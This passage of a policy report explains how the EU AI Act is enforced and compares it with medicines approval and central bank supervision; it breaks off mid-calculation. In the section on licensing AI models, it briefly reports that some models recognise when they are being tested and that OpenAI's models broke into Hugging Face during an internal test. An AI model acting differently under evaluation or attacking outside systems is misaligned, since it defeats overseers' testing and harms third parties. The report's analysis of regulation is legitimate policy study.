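Most companies that sell AI products in Europe will deal with a national authority rather than the AI Office. The Commission alone enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, but member states supervise most AI systems. The AI omnibus moved supervision of some of these systems to Brussels. The AI Office has had sole charge of them since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.

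### The national authorities

Every member state has to name at least two kinds of authority. A market surveillance authority checks AI systems that are already on sale. It can demand documents, data sets and source code, order corrections and impose fines, and anyone who suspects a breach can complain to it. A notifying authority approves the bodies that carry out the independent assessments some high-risk systems need before they go on sale. It does not assess systems itself, as Marcelin explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), a note for the European Parliament.

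A government can divide market surveillance among several authorities, but one must be the single point of contact for the public, the Commission and other states. Cyprus gave every role to its Commissioner of Communications. Ireland divided market surveillance among 15 existing bodies, and Finland also used existing regulators, including those for energy, transport and medicines. A medicines regulator already understands hospitals but may have no staff who understand AI. A single authority can put a country's few AI specialists in one office, but they will know less about each industry.

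Many governments missed the August 2025 deadline for naming these authorities. Even among the eight that had notified a single point of contact by March 2026, three had still not formally adopted the decision at home, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. The latest full count comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risks. On 17 June 2026, it found that:

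- nine states had named both a market surveillance and a notifying authority;
- twelve had named one of the two, drafted a law or announced a plan;
- six (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece) had named neither.

Germany was among the twelve, but its law took effect on 29 July and put the Federal Network Agency in charge, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*. That probably raises the nine to ten. Denmark's place among them is less certain. The Institute cites a 2025 Danish law that named three market surveillance authorities, but *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler*, an August 2026 report in the Danish newspaper B.T., says the country had yet to appoint its supervisor. The 2025 law may not have covered the rules that took effect that month.

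The Commission can take a government to court if it is late in putting an authority in place. The delay has done limited damage so far because most rules for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027. But the Act's bans, such as the one on social scoring, already apply. If a banned system falls under national supervision and the country has no authority, its victims have nowhere to complain under the Act.

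The European AI Board, where the member states' representatives meet, connects the national authorities with the Commission. Jean Carberry chairs it, according to Uuk. The AI Office and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, attend as observers. The Board pools expertise, gives guidance and helps national authorities cooperate, but it cannot order any of them to open a case or change a decision. Marcelin reports that researchers worry companies will face stricter supervision in some countries than in others because national authorities handle so much of the enforcement.

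### What Article 75 gives to the AI Office

Article 75 of the AI Act divides AI systems between the two levels. As amended in 2026, it makes the AI Office the only supervisor of two groups:

- systems built on a general-purpose model, if the same company or corporate group developed both the model and the system;
- systems that are very large online platforms or search engines, or that form part of one, whoever made the model.

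The Commission designates a platform or search engine as very large if about 10% of the EU's population visits it each month. EU Law Analysis (2026), a legal blog, names Google, X, LinkedIn, TikTok, Temu, Booking.com and Zalando among those designated.

It is practical for a single supervisor to oversee both a model and its maker's products because, if a chatbot gives dangerous advice, the fault may lie in the model or in the filters around it. The Commission's first draft applied only when the same company provided the model and the product. Parliament and the Council extended the rule to corporate groups, so a developer cannot avoid the AI Office by putting its model and its chatbot in separate subsidiaries.

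Four kinds of system in the first group stay with national authorities:

- systems related to products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices;
- safety components of critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply;
- systems provided by police forces, border authorities and, for their financial services, financial institutions;
- systems that help courts administer justice.

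These exceptions do not apply to the second group. If a very large shopping site added a credit-scoring tool for its customers, the AI Office would supervise the tool, even if a bank had provided it.

The AI Office supervises the companies that make these systems, and it supervises users only if they belong to the same corporate group as the maker. National authorities supervise all other organisations that use the systems. For example, if a Portuguese insurer uses a model maker's chatbot to reply to customers, the AI Office supervises the model maker and a Portuguese authority supervises the insurer.

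### Four cases

| System | Supervisor | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A model maker's own chatbot | AI Office | The same company made the model and the chatbot |
| The Lyon company's hiring tool, built on a Californian laboratory's model | French market surveillance authority | Different companies made the model and the tool |
| A bank's credit scorer | National financial supervisor | The bank did not make the underlying model or, if it did, the exception for financial institutions applies |
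| A border authority's own screening system | National authority | The authority did not make the underlying model or, if it did, the exception for border authorities applies |

If the Californian laboratory bought the Lyon company, the AI Office in Brussels would take over supervision of the hiring tool, even though the software had stayed the same. The AI Office would also take over if LinkedIn built the tool into its platform. If the laboratory sold a rival hiring tool of its own, employers in Paris could choose between two similar products, one supervised by the AI Office and the other by a French authority.

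The French authority could also have difficulty supervising the Lyon company. It might find that the tool ranks women below equally qualified men, and the company might blame the model. The authority has no power over the model, but if it cannot get the information it needs, it can ask the AI Office under Article 75. The Office then has 30 days to supply whatever the Office considers relevant.

The exception for banks will seldom matter, because most credit scorers use ordinary statistics or another company's model and so were never in the first group. It would matter only if a bank trained its own general-purpose model. National financial supervisors would then check the credit scorer, even at the large banks that the ECB supervises directly.

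The border case is less clear than the table suggests. In the text that the European Parliament and Council adopted, the exception covers systems "provided by" border authorities. If a model maker builds a screening system on its own model and sells it to a border authority, the exception, read literally, does not apply. The AI Office would then supervise the maker, and a national authority would supervise the border guards. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, a summary of the law, instead describes the exception as covering systems "used for" border management, which would leave both the maker and the border guards to national authorities.

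The exception for courts gives the literal reading some support, because it depends on what a system does and not on who provides it. The legislators could have worded the border exception the same way but did not. But according to the preamble, national authorities should keep responsibility where a sector already has its own supervision. Governments also guard their control over borders closely, so they are likely to prefer CADE's version.

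### How the two levels work together

Suppose Lithuania's communications regulator receives complaints that a model maker's chatbot produces intimate images of real people. The AI Office has sole charge of the chatbot, so the regulator cannot open its own case against the maker. But it can send the AI Office a request through Lithuania's single point of contact, naming the company, describing the facts and identifying the rules it suspects the company of breaking.

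The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request. It has four months to tell the Lithuanians either that it intends to use its powers or why it does not. If it goes ahead, it must keep them informed of major developments, but it has no deadline for finishing. A state that has not named a single point of contact cannot use this procedure, so governments that are late in setting up their own supervision also have less influence over the AI Office's.

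The AI Office also depends on national authorities, especially for inspections. Before it inspects a company, it must tell the authority of the state where the company or its legal representative is based. If the company obstructs the inspectors, the authority of the state concerned has to help them, with the police if necessary. The AI Office can also ask a national authority to carry out an inspection on its behalf, or borrow national experts if their employer agrees. It will probably do this often because it has so few technical staff.

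In some countries, the AI Office must get a national court's permission to enter business premises. The judge can check that the use of force would be neither arbitrary nor excessive, and can ask why the AI Office suspects a breach. But the judge cannot decide whether the inspection is necessary or demand the AI Office's case file. Only the EU's Court of Justice can rule on whether the decision to inspect was lawful. Without these limits, a court in one country could block an inspection that courts elsewhere would allow.

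Other rules keep national authorities informed without giving them a veto. The maker of a high-risk system that the AI Office supervises reports serious incidents to the Office, which passes the information to the authority in the maker's home state. The AI Office must notify the national authority before it takes a system off that country's market. The national authority must assist if an investigation requires access to a public body's data or AI system.

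No published case has tested these arrangements. The Commission was still consulting on some of the detailed procedures in November 2026. In the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), Uuk and Eliška Andrš supported the draft's rules on access to the case file but wanted better protection for outsiders who give the Commission information.

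### Data protection: the home state leads

The EU divided the work differently in its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018. A company that handles personal data across several member states deals mainly with the authority of the state where it has its main establishment. This "lead authority" investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. If any of them object and the authorities cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, issues a binding decision.

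The arrangement spares companies 27 parallel investigations. But Google, Meta, Apple, TikTok and LinkedIn all have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission became the lead authority for companies with hundreds of millions of users in other countries. If it works slowly, people in Spain or Poland have to wait too.

Other authorities have sometimes found the Irish authority too lenient as well as too slow. After investigating Meta's transfers of Facebook users' data to the United States, it proposed ordering the company to stop the transfers but not fining it. The Board overruled this proposal, and in May 2023 the Irish authority fined Meta €1.2 billion, the largest penalty under the GDPR to date.

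The Irish authority answers its critics by pointing to the size of its fines. In its annual report for 2022, it said it had issued two thirds of the fines imposed across Europe that year. This must mean two thirds by value, since Germany alone issues hundreds of smaller fines a year. In 2024 Ireland's fines on LinkedIn and Meta came to €652 million. These figures are a fair answer to the charge that the authority never punishes large companies, but they do not address the complaint that it closes nearly all individual cases without a substantive decision. Some of those cases do end in a settlement that satisfies the person who complained.

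The EU has reformed the procedure but kept the lead authority. A regulation adopted in November 2025, which will apply from April 2027, gives authorities 15 months to investigate a cross-border case and up to 12 more if it is especially complex. These limits exclude any time authorities then spend on a dispute before the Board.

### Online platforms: the Commission leads

The delays in Ireland were well known by the time the EU wrote the Digital Services Act (DSA), its law on online platforms. The DSA put the Commission in charge of the largest platforms and search engines and left smaller ones to national authorities. National authorities still kept a role in some cases against the largest platforms. In May 2026 Ireland's media regulator opened investigations of Facebook and Instagram, partly to check whether users could easily choose how the platforms select what they see.

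The Commission imposed its first fine under the DSA in December 2025. It fined X €120 million, partly because anyone could buy the blue tick that users took as a sign of a genuine account, as Pingen explains in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (2026). In May 2026 it fined the shopping site Temu €200 million, largely because Temu's 2024 assessment of the risk from illegal products was weak, according to Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead*, a law firm's note. In July it fined AliExpress €550 million for failing to control sales of unsafe or illegal goods, as Chávarri reports in *La Comisión Europea multa con 550 millones a AliExpress* (2026). These were its only DSA fines by early December 2026, and they totalled €870 million, less than a single fine Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023.

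The table compares them with three of Ireland's best-known data protection cases.

| Company and subject | Regulator | Opened | Fined | Months | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp: what it told users about their data | Ireland | December 2018 | September 2021 | 33 | €225 million |
| Meta: data transfers to the United States | Ireland | August 2020 | May 2023 | 33 | €1.2 billion |
| TikTok: data transfers to China | Ireland | September 2021 | May 2025 | 44 | €530 million |
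| X: blue ticks, advertising records and researchers' access to data | Commission | December 2023 | December 2025 | 24 | €120 million |
| AliExpress: illegal and unsafe goods | Commission | March 2024 | July 2026 | 28 | €550 million |
| Temu: assessment of risks from illegal goods | Commission | October 2024 | May 2026 | 19 | €200 million |

The Commission took about 24 months on average and the Irish authority about 37, but these averages overstate the Commission's speed advantage. Its powers over the largest platforms date only from August 2023, so none of its cases could have lasted 44 months by December 2026, and its slowest cases are still open. It began investigating Meta in April 2024 and, more than two and a half years later, had reached only preliminary findings on scam advertisements, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital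 Services Act* (2026). The Irish figures also include time spent resolving other authorities' objections, a stage that DSA cases do not have.

The Commission negotiates changes to platforms as well as fining them. On 30 November 2026, it bound Meta to its promise to simplify the reporting of illegal posts on Facebook and Instagram (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Users will need two clicks instead of the previous 11 to 20.

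The Temu cases show how hard it can be to turn a fine into better conduct. In October 2026 the Commission accepted the company's plan for correcting its risk assessment, the main issue in the first case (Euronews, *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan*, 2026). Three weeks later, in a second case, the Commission issued preliminary findings that Temu's controls against illegal products were too weak. The AI Act also requires developers of the most advanced models to both assess and reduce risks, so the AI Office could end up bringing two cases in the same way.

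### Which design did the AI Act follow?

For the largest AI companies, Article 75 follows the DSA. A developer with its European headquarters in Dublin will answer to the AI Office for its chatbot, so Ireland's willingness to enforce the law will matter much less than it does in data protection.

For other AI systems, the Act departs from both designs and borrows from product-safety law, under which each national authority supervises its own market and there is no lead authority. If the Lyon company sells its hiring tool in Spain, the Spanish authority can act without waiting for France. A lenient home authority therefore cannot protect a company throughout the EU. But the company may have to explain the same software to several authorities, which may disagree about whether it complies.

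Central supervision also removes a safeguard that data protection law provides. When the Irish authority did not want to fine Meta, the other national authorities could overrule it. If the AI Office declines to act against a chatbot, it must give its reasons to the national authority that asked it to act, but neither that authority nor the AI Board can overrule it.

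## How does Europe approve medicines, and would the method suit AI?

The AI Act lets a developer release a model before answering the regulator's questions, whereas medicines law bars a company from selling a new drug until a public authority has examined the evidence and approved it. Lecanemab, which the Japanese company Eisai sells as Leqembi for early Alzheimer's disease, shows how this works in Europe. It was harder to get approved than most medicines, so it went through stages that an uncontroversial drug skips.

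### From the trial to the licence

Eisai had to produce the evidence itself. In its main trial, it enrolled 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's, gave about half the drug and the rest a placebo, and followed them for 18 months. On an 18-point scale of dementia, the treated patients got worse by 1.21 points and the others by 1.66, so the drug slowed the decline by about 27%. But scans showed brain swelling, which usually causes no symptoms but can be fatal, in 12.6% of the treated patients and 1.7% of those on placebo.

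The EMA advises companies to meet its staff about seven months before they apply. Eisai applied in January 2023. Its application went to the Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use, on which every member state has a seat. The committee puts two of its members, a rapporteur and a co-rapporteur, in charge of each medicine, and each works with a team of assessors from national medicines agencies. According to EMA's *The evaluation of medicines, step-by-step*, the two teams write their reports independently, and other committee members check their reasoning. A separate safety committee studies the company's plan for managing the drug's risks. National inspectors visit factories or trial sites if the rapporteurs request it.

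The committee has 210 days, but the clock stops while the company answers questions:

- By day 120 the committee sends its first list of questions, and the clock usually stops for three months.
- By day 180 it has studied the answers and usually sends a second list, which stops the clock for another month.
- By day 210 it adopts its opinion. If it still has major objections, it usually hears the company in person first.

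Including the stops, a review usually takes about a year. The committee mostly decides by consensus. When it cannot, the majority decides, and the EMA publishes the names and reasons of the members who disagreed.

In July 2024 the committee recommended refusing lecanemab because it thought the small benefit did not outweigh the risk of swelling and bleeding in the brain. Eisai asked for a re-examination, in which two different rapporteurs take over and the company cannot bring new evidence. This time the committee looked separately at patients with no more than one copy of ApoE4, a gene variant that makes the swelling more likely. Swelling occurred in 8.9% of that group, and in November the committee recommended approval for those patients only.

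The Commission makes the final decision because EU law limits what an agency may decide alone. It asked the committee to consider newer safety information and then approved the drug in April 2025, 27 months after Eisai applied. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had given full approval in July 2023. EUPATI's *Assessment, opinion and EC decision* explains that the Commission's decision is legally binding and covers every EU member state plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

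Supervision continues after approval because trials miss rare harms. If a side effect affects one patient in 1,000, there is a 5% chance that no one in a trial of 3,000 people will have it. Doctors and companies therefore report suspected side effects to a European database, and the safety committee can recommend new warnings or a withdrawal. The weight-loss drug rimonabant entered the European market in 2006. The EMA recommended suspending it in October 2008, after finding that it roughly doubled the risk of psychiatric disorders. The FDA's advisers had voted against it in 2007 over the same risk. For lecanemab, the Commission required doctors to enter every patient in a register and Eisai to run a further safety study.

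### Why national experts do most of the work

The EMA has about 900 staff, but it draws on several thousand experts from national agencies. When it opened in 1995, those agencies already employed most of the people in Europe who knew how to assess a drug, and still needed them for their own work. A permanent staff with specialists in every field would also be expensive and often idle, because the committee may have to judge a gene therapy one month and an antibiotic the next. National agencies are probably more willing to accept an assessment that their own people helped write.

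The EMA depends on the national agencies that lend it experts. When the United Kingdom left the EU, the EMA lost one of its most active national agencies and had to hand more than 370 medicines to rapporteurs elsewhere. Independence is also hard to ensure in rare diseases, where there are few experts and many of them do research on the drugs in question. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation laying down Union procedures for the authorisation and supervision* (2026), the compromise text of a new medicines law, suggests letting such experts comment on an assessment but excluding them from the discussion and the decision.

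Only some medicines have to use the central route. Under the new law, these include medicines made by biotechnology, gene and cell therapies, drugs for rare diseases, priority antibiotics and, in general, medicines with a new active substance. Lecanemab, an antibody made by biotechnology, had to use it. Companies can also choose it for some other medicines, if the medicine is innovative or a single approval would benefit patients. Most generic copies of older drugs use one of the national routes.

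| Route | When a company uses it | Who assesses the medicine | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | For most new kinds of medicine | The EMA's committees | The Commission, for the whole EU |
| Decentralised | To enter several countries with a medicine that none has approved | One "reference" state, whose report the others review | Each country concerned |
| Mutual recognition | To extend an approval from one country to others | The first country, whose report the others review | Each further country |
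| National | To sell in a single country | That country's agency | That country's agency |

Under the decentralised and mutual-recognition routes, a country can object if it sees a potential serious risk to public health. If the countries cannot agree, the EMA's committee gives an opinion and the Commission makes a decision that binds them all. So national regulators keep most of the routine work, but none can block a medicine indefinitely after the others have accepted it.

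### What the 2026 reform changes

The European Parliament approved the new law on 25 November 2026. It enters into force on 23 December, but most of it will not apply until December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from EPTRI, a research network for children's medicines.

The reform gives the committee 180 days instead of 210. The Commission will have to decide within 46 days of the opinion, according to Chambers' *EU reaches pharma package deal*, instead of the current 67. Together these changes save 51 days at most. They do not reduce the time companies take to reply, known as the clock-stop, which in 2022 was longer on average than the assessment itself, according to Citeline's *EMA Tightens Clock-Stop Rules To Address Impact On Drug Approval Timelines*. The committee will be able to end a review within 90 days if the company's data are too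 poor to assess and the company does not fix them.

The EMA will also cut its scientific committees for human medicines from five to two, and approvals will normally last indefinitely instead of needing renewal. For some important medicines, the committee will be able to examine batches of data as the company completes them. It will also be able to use evidence from sources other than the applicant, which should make it harder for a company to win approval by leaving out unfavourable results.

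### How fast and how safe is it?

The FDA reviews new drugs faster than the EMA. Downing, Zhang and Ross compared the two regulators' reviews from 2011 to 2015 in *Regulatory Review of New Therapeutic Agents* (2017), and found that the median review took 306 days at the FDA and 383 at the EMA. The 77-day difference matters to a patient with a fatal disease. It is less clear that Europe's longer reviews lead to better decisions, since a review can take longer because the regulator is more careful or because it works slowly.

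Europe can approve a medicine for a serious disease sooner, on less complete evidence, if the company promises further studies. This conditional approval lasts one year, and the company has to apply to renew it. The EMA reviewed the scheme's first ten years in *Conditional marketing authorisation* (2017). Of the 30 medicines that had received conditional approval by mid-2016, 11 had moved to full approval, 17 were still conditional, and companies had withdrawn two for commercial reasons. Those that reached full approval took four years on average. The Commission had not revoked any. That may mean the committee chose well, or that regulators find it hard to take away a drug that patients already use.

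The blood-cancer drug Blenrep suggests that the difficulty is real. It received conditional approval in August 2020. In November 2022 a follow-up trial failed to show that it held back the disease for longer than an existing treatment, but the drug kept its licence until the Commission refused to renew it in February 2024. The Commission approved it again in 2025, in combination with other drugs, based on new trials. The United States has a similar scheme and similar delays. Naci, Smalley and Kesselheim (2017) followed drugs the FDA approved early between 2009 and 2013. At least three years after approval, companies had completed only 19 of the 38 confirmatory studies the FDA had required.

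Safety withdrawals are the most visible sign of a mistaken approval. *How safe are new drugs?*, a Canadian study, found that 4.2% of the drugs approved in Canada between 1990 and 2009 were later withdrawn for safety reasons. An American study cited there put the figure at 16 of 548, or 2.9%, and European figures are broadly similar. The Canadian rate hardly changed over the 20 years, although reports of side effects rose about ninefold between 1998 and 2011 while prescriptions only doubled. Doctors may have become better at reporting, or monitoring may have improved while the first review became less strict, with the two changes cancelling out. The withdrawal rate alone cannot show which explanation is right.

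The best-known evidence that haste causes harm comes from the United States. A 1992 law let the FDA charge drug companies fees in return for faster reviews, and the FDA set itself deadlines. By 2008 it promised to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six for priority drugs. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

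Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that approvals bunched in the weeks before a deadline. Drugs approved in the last two months before their deadlines had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal compared with drugs approved at other times, and 4.4 times the odds of a new warning of the most serious kind. If 2% of the other drugs were withdrawn, 5.5 times the odds would mean that about 10% of the last-minute ones were. But withdrawals are rare, so the withdrawal estimate is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 27.8, or from 2.6% to 36% of last-minute drugs in the same example.

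One objection is that difficult drugs take longer to review, so more of them come up against the deadline. If that explained the safety problems, drugs that overran the deadline should look at least as bad. The comparison group included those drugs, but it also included easy ones that the FDA had approved early. Citeline's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported that the FDA prepared a rebuttal as soon as the study appeared. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) again found that decisions piled up before deadlines and that these approvals had more safety problems. *Time Enough for Safety* (Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli) disputed that analysis too. The bunching seems well established, but whether it causes harm is still disputed. Europe's clock-stops should reduce the pressure in any case, because a committee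 with doubts can ask another question instead of having to decide.

### The case for licensing AI models

The American lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed *An FDA for Algorithms* in 2017. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke licences. Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop developed the comparison further in *Safe before sale* (2023), for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. They wanted developers to pass a series of approval gates and regulators to keep monitoring after release.

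The main attraction of approving AI models this way is that missing evidence would count against the developer. Eisai could not sell lecanemab in Europe while the committee had serious doubts about it. Under the AI Act, a model whose safety is equally doubtful stays on sale until the Commission has grounds to restrict it. The developer knows the model best and can afford to test it, so it seems reasonable to make the developer show that the model is safe.

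That proof may be hard to produce. In the earlier example, a model raises a novice's chance of making a dangerous pathogen from 1% to 3%. Detecting this increase by the usual medical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real effect) would require about 770 novices with the model and 770 without it. Together, that is nearly as many people as took part in the lecanemab trial, which followed each patient for 18 months. No ethics committee would let the novices attempt the real pathogen, so researchers would have to use harmless substitutes and then argue about how well these predict the danger. Some models can also recognise that they are being tested, a problem that doesn't arise with medicines.

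Medicines regulation also offers a way to release a product in stages. A company normally gives a new drug to a few dozen people, then to hundreds and then to thousands, and it can stop if something goes wrong. An AI developer could likewise move from closed tests to a small group of vetted users and then to the public, with the regulator's consent at each step. A one-year conditional licence might suit a model with clear benefits and poorly understood risks. Blenrep stayed on sale long after its trial failed, so the licence should probably lapse automatically if the developer has not delivered the promised studies.

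Harm from AI would be harder to track after release than harm from drugs. A doctor who reports a side effect usually knows which drug the patient took and at what dose. The victim of an attack by an AI agent may not know whose model it was, as happened to Hugging Face. A licence could require developers to keep records that let investigators trace an attack to a model.

### Pills have labels

A medicine's licence names the disease, the dose and the patients. The committee first rejected lecanemab, but could later approve it because the licence excluded the people at greatest risk. A general-purpose AI model has no defined use or set of users. The same model may help thousands of students learn chemistry and help one person make a poison, and a regulator cannot weigh the benefits against the harm without knowing what people will do with it. Doctors do prescribe medicines for uses outside the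 licence, but a doctor still has to decide that the patient should have the drug.

A regulator could license uses instead of models. A company would then need evidence from patients to sell a chatbot for diagnosing skin cancer, but none to use the same model to draft letters. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems already follow this logic, though most such systems don't need a regulator's permission. Licensing by use could work well for the Lyon company's hiring tool, but it would not stop the poisoner, who would not apply for a licence.

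For dangers of that kind, a regulator could set a capability threshold and require a licence only for models that can do something specific and dangerous, such as guide a novice through making a pathogen. The regulator would then judge whether the developer's safeguards were good enough, without having to add up the value of every other use. The weakness is that somebody has to test every model that might cross the threshold, and training compute is only a rough guide to which models those are. A developer that wanted to avoid the licence would also have a reason not to test thoroughly. Even so, licensing by capability seems the more promising approach for the largest models, with approval by use for products in fields such as medicine.

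### Models keep changing

AI developers retrain models that are already on sale, change their instructions and connect them to new tools, and any of these changes can make earlier tests out of date. If every update needed a new licence, developers might leave known faults in place to avoid another review.

Medicines can change after approval too. When a company changes how it makes a drug, it can apply to vary the approval. *A new pharmaceutical framework for Europe* (2026), a presentation by the Commission's health department, DG SANTE, describes how the EU reform goes further with "platform" approvals. These cover medicines with a fixed component and a variable one, which doctors can adapt to a patient or a group of patients within limits set in advance. Similarly, the FDA lets manufacturers of medical devices that use AI submit a plan of future changes with their application, and then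 make those changes without applying again.

A model licence could cover small updates on the same terms. It would work less well for changes that gave the model new abilities. Regulators most need to see these changes, and developers cannot always predict which updates will produce new abilities.

A year-long review would be too slow for most AI models, but the first Covid-19 vaccine shows that the EMA can be much quicker. It began examining BioNTech and Pfizer's data in October 2020, before the main trial had finished. The companies formally applied on 1 December, and the Commission gave conditional approval on 21 December. An AI regulator could similarly save time by testing early versions of a model during training. But the EMA gave that vaccine exceptional priority and could rely on decades of vaccine research. An AI regulator would have neither advantage if several developers applied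 at once.

### Harm before release

A licence to sell would not have stopped OpenAI's models from breaking into Hugging Face, because the break-in happened during an internal test. Medicines law also requires a company to get permission before it tests a drug on people. But those rules mainly protect volunteers who have agreed to take a risk, and nobody at Hugging Face had agreed to the risk from OpenAI's test.

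Medicines that contain genetically modified organisms are a closer match, since the organisms might spread from the patient to other people. The new EU law requires the company to assess that danger and explain how it will contain the organisms. Experts from national authorities will jointly examine the assessments for clinical trials. A similar rule for AI would require a developer to have a containment plan and a regulator's consent before testing the hacking ability of a very capable model. This would require narrowing the AI Act's exemption for research.

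European regulators could not enforce such a rule directly in California. The EMA faces the same problem with trials held outside Europe. EU law deals with it by requiring companies to declare, when they apply to sell a drug, that their foreign trials met the EU's ethical standards. The EU could ask AI developers for similar assurances about their tests, but a developer that never meant to sell its model in Europe would have no reason to give them.

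## What changed when banks came under central supervision?

Bank supervision is closer to the AI Office's job than medicines regulation is, because AI developers keep changing what they sell. Bank supervisors watch a whole firm for as long as it stays in business, while the EMA judges medicines one at a time. Banking is also one of the few fields where researchers can measure the effect of central supervision, because in November 2014 the EU moved some banks to the ECB and left others with national supervisors, under the same capital rules.

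### Three degrees of centralisation

After the 2008 financial crisis, the EU set up three European Supervisory Authorities, which began work in 2011. The European Banking Authority covers banks, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority covers insurers and pension funds, and ESMA covers securities markets. They draft technical standards, which the Commission adopts as law, and try to get national supervisors to apply the rules consistently. National authorities still supervise nearly all firms. ESMA directly supervises only a few kinds of firm, such as credit rating agencies and trade repositories (databases of financial contracts), according to the Council of the EU's *Presidency Steering Note on the Market Integration and Supervision Package* (2026).

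The Single Supervisory Mechanism of 2014 went much further by putting every "significant" bank in the participating countries under the ECB's direct supervision. A bank is significant if its assets exceed €30 billion or a fifth of its home country's annual output, or if it has asked for help from the euro area's rescue funds (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, *Supranational Supervision*, 2022). The three largest banks in each country normally count too, whatever their size. In March 2023 the 111 significant banks held almost 82% of all banking assets, according to the ECB's *Single Supervisory Mechanism*. National authorities supervise the other banks, but the ECB can take over supervision of one that is close to failing or threatens financial stability.

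The newest body, the Anti-Money Laundering Authority in Frankfurt, falls between these two designs. From 2028 it is to supervise about 40 banks and other financial firms directly. It will choose them from firms that operate in at least six member states, based on their risk of being used for money laundering. National supervisors will continue to supervise the rest, and the Authority will coordinate their work.

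### Inside a joint supervisory team

The ECB sets up a joint supervisory team for each significant bank. A coordinator employed by the ECB leads it for three to five years and generally comes from a different country than the bank, according to the ECB's *Joint Supervisory Teams*. The coordinator oversees sub-coordinators from the national supervisors and experts from both the ECB and those supervisors. For an Italian bank with a large Austrian subsidiary, a Finnish coordinator might work with sub-coordinators from Rome and Vienna.

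Every year the team reviews the bank's risks and proposes how much capital it should hold above the legal minimum. It also plans inspections of the bank's offices, which separate teams carry out. The ECB's Supervisory Board, on which all the national supervisors sit, agrees on a draft decision, which is adopted unless the ECB's Governing Council objects.

Under rules published by Better Regulation, the national authorities choose which of their staff join a team, but the ECB can require them to change their choice. National staff bring local knowledge, and a foreign coordinator has less reason to protect the bank. Coordinators and members rotate so that they do not grow too close to the bank's managers. The Anti-Money Laundering Authority will also use joint teams, and the EU's 2024 regulation on the Authority requires team members to follow the central coordinator's instructions.

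In practice, the mix of ECB and national staff on a team depends on who has staff to spare. The ECB underestimated the work, and four months after it began supervising banks, two of its supervisory departments asked for 117 more permanent posts. At several of the smaller significant German banks, the coordinator was the only team member from the ECB, and the rest came from the German authorities.

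The ECB also needs national staff because it sometimes has to apply national law. Many EU banking rules are regulations, which apply in the same words in every member state. Others are directives, which each state writes into its own law, and the ECB must apply each state's version. For example, a directive requires bank directors to be of good repute, so the ECB judges a director in Athens under Greek law and one in Amsterdam under Dutch law. It also applies national law where an EU regulation leaves governments a choice. The AI Act is a regulation, so the AI Office will face this problem less often.

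### American examiners who take turns

In theory, central supervision could be better or worse. *The architecture of supervision* (2019), an ECB working paper, weighs a central supervisor's broader view of the banking system against its greater distance from the banks.

A bank that plans to take risks may choose a lenient supervisor, so simply comparing banks under different supervisors cannot show what difference the supervisor makes. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) avoids this problem by comparing how state and federal examiners in the United States rated the same banks. Since the mid-1990s, the two kinds of examiner have taken turns inspecting many state-licensed banks, switching every 12 months, or every 18 for small banks, whatever condition the bank is in.

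Examiners rate each bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious trouble). Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to 3 or worse, according to Agarwal and colleagues' 2013 manuscript. State examiners made the rest, but they also made most of the upgrades, which partly undid the federal downgrades. Banks held more capital, reported more bad loans and made lower profits while federal examiners were in charge.

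Agarwal and colleagues doubt that state and federal examiners were sensibly dividing the work, with the state doing a quick check and the federal examiners a thorough one, because the gap between the two widened when the local economy was weak, which is when a bank most needs a thorough examination. States with relatively lenient examiners also had more bank failures, and selling off their failed banks' assets brought larger losses.

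State supervisors objected to the study, and their association sent the researchers comments on a draft (CSBS 2012). Some suspected bias because two of the four researchers worked at Federal Reserve banks, and the Federal Reserve was one of the federal supervisors in the comparison. It is reasonable to worry that this affected how the researchers interpreted the results, but it does not explain why the same bank's ratings went up and down with the rota. A more serious limit is that the rota covered only banks rated 1 or 2 at their last examination, most of them small, so the results may not apply to very large banks or to banks already in trouble.

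### German banks that changed supervisor

Haselmann, Singla and Vig studied Europe's move to central supervision at the 43 German banks that used their own models to estimate how risky their loans were. The ECB took over supervision of 29 of these banks, and the other 14 stayed with the German authorities.

A bank has to fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, which absorbs losses. How much capital it needs depends on each loan's "risk weight", which these banks calculate with models that supervisors approve and check. A strict supervisor can make a bank use higher weights. If two banks lend to the same company and one reports a much lower weight, the reason may be that its supervisor is more lenient.

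The researchers looked at companies that borrowed from both groups of banks. If a company became riskier, both groups should have raised its risk weight, so any difference in the change probably came from supervision. After the ECB took over, its banks' weights rose by 7.1 percentage points compared with those of the banks that stayed. For a loan of €100 million with a weight of 50%, and a capital requirement of 10.5%, the effect would be:

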